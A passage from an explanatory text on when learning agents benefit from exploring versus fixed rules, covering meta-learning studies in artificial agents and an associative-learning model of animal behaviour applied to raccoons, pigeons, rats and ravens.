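(The spreads are standard deviations.) In the third row, the risky option is so rarely worth choosing that there is little to learn. In the fourth row, an agent that already knew the risky option's true average could expect to earn about 40 over its lifetime, but the payments vary so much that an agent would lose more by finding out the average than it would gain. When the agent makes ten times as many choices, exploring is worthwhile again.

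Lange and Sprekeler found the same division in trained networks. Some learned to gather evidence and adapt, while others settled on a fixed rule, depending on how uncertain the environment was, how hard the task was to learn and how long the agent's lifetime was. A fixed rule can therefore be best even when circumstances vary widely. An agent trained in the conditions of the fourth row would probably keep avoiding the risky option if its lifetime became longer, because learning to explore would not have helped it during training.

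Zheng Xiong and colleagues reported in 2021 that agents that had learned to adapt using memory alone generally couldn't adapt to tasks outside the range they had trained on. Methods that kept adjusting the network's connections usually could, though some failed because they explored poorly. Letting the memory-based agents resume ordinary learning on the new tasks largely solved the problem, but this brings back some of the slowness that learning from memory had avoided.

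Training on a wider range of tasks also helps. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained an agent on a huge variety of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent adapted to new, hand-designed tasks about as quickly as human players did. But the new tasks had the same kinds of world and rules as the training tasks, so they tested flexibility less than a change of game would.

In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues had a computer discover the rule that adjusts an agent's connections. Agents trained with this rule did well on sets of games that were not used to discover it. Agents using the rule still need long training in each new game, so the results show that a way of learning can carry over widely, but not that it allows fast adaptation.

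### Simple rules tuned by evolution

Evolution can also shape how an animal learns, by adjusting what it notices and which actions it tries. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, argue that this could be enough for simple associative rules to produce flexible behaviour, including tool use and self-control. Their model stores one value for each action in each situation, v, and another for the situation itself, w. After an action leads to a new situation:

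change in v = α × (u + w(new) − v)

change in w(old) = α′ × (u + w(new) − w(old))

Here u is the inborn value of the new situation, such as a positive number for tasting food, and α and α′ are learning rates. Because w is part of both errors, a situation that often leads to food becomes rewarding in itself. The animal can then learn an action even if all it does is bring the animal to that situation. Over time, value spreads backwards from the food, as in temporal-difference learning.

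An animal using these rules can eventually learn long sequences, but it has to come across the food first. Suppose a task needs four correct actions in a row, each from a choice of ten, and any mistake sends the animal back to the start. It would need about 10^4 = 10,000 attempts. If an inherited bias halves the number of actions it tries at each step, this falls to 5^4 = 625. As in the sample bound, the saving comes from having fewer possibilities to test. But if the bias rules out a correct action, the animal won't learn the task.

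Circumstances can also help. An animal that sometimes starts close to the food can learn the last step first and then work backwards. Enquist and colleagues applied this idea in a simulation of chimpanzees learning to crack nuts, which takes five actions: picking up a nut, placing it on a stone, picking up another stone, striking and eating. Young chimpanzees try about 40 different actions with nuts and stones, so there are around 100 million possible five-action sequences. The simulated chimpanzee learned to crack nuts in about 1,500 attempts, given that most mistakes didn't send it back to the start and it occasionally stole an open nut from its mother.

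An experiment with black rats supports the idea that starting near the food matters. The rats couldn't learn to strip closed pine cones for their seeds, even after three months. Some learned when the researchers gave them partly opened cones, and young rats raised by skilled mothers consistently learned the whole sequence.

The model can also reproduce learning that goes wrong. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the action's learned value, and evolution can give some actions a higher β (beta) than others. Suppose that for the Brelands' raccoon, which held on to its coins, depositing a coin has v = 1.5 and β = 1, while keeping it has v = 1 and β = 3. The raccoon then keeps the coin e^3/(e^3 + e^1.5), or 82%, of the time, although it has learned that depositing it is better. Both values are zero at the start of training, so the higher β has no effect,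 which explains why the problem appears only after some success.

Enquist and colleagues describe a trade-off between learning the best behaviour in any environment, perhaps slowly, and learning quickly in environments that suit the animal's biases. Evolution can shift a species towards either, but a given set of biases is still a disadvantage in environments it doesn't suit.

What an animal can tell apart also limits its flexibility. In an experiment by Patricia Cronin, pecking a red light led to a yellow light, then a blue one, then food. Pecking a green light led to blue, then yellow, then no food. Pigeons pecked green about 90% of the time. In the model, blue becomes rewarding because it sometimes comes just before food, and pecking green brings blue straight away. A pigeon that remembered which light came first could have avoided the mistake, but remembering longer sequences gives an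 animal many more cases to learn about.

In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) applied the model to experiments in which apes and ravens seemed to plan ahead. In one, ravens learned to exchange a bottle cap for food. Later they chose a cap over other objects, even when they had to wait 15 minutes to use it and could have taken a small piece of food instead. The simulated ravens did the same, because training had made the cap itself more rewarding than the small piece of food. A version of the model without w couldn't learn this.

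The model didn't match all the results. It underestimated how well the ravens did with a stone tool. In a test where two apes no longer had to use the tool, it overestimated how often they would bring back the right one. The experimenters also kept rewarding correct choices, so the animals could learn during the tests. Lind therefore recommends testing animals without rewards.

Adams and Dickinson had already used such a test with the rats they had put off one food. Like other models that store only a value for each action, Enquist and colleagues' model can't easily explain why those rats pressed the lever less.
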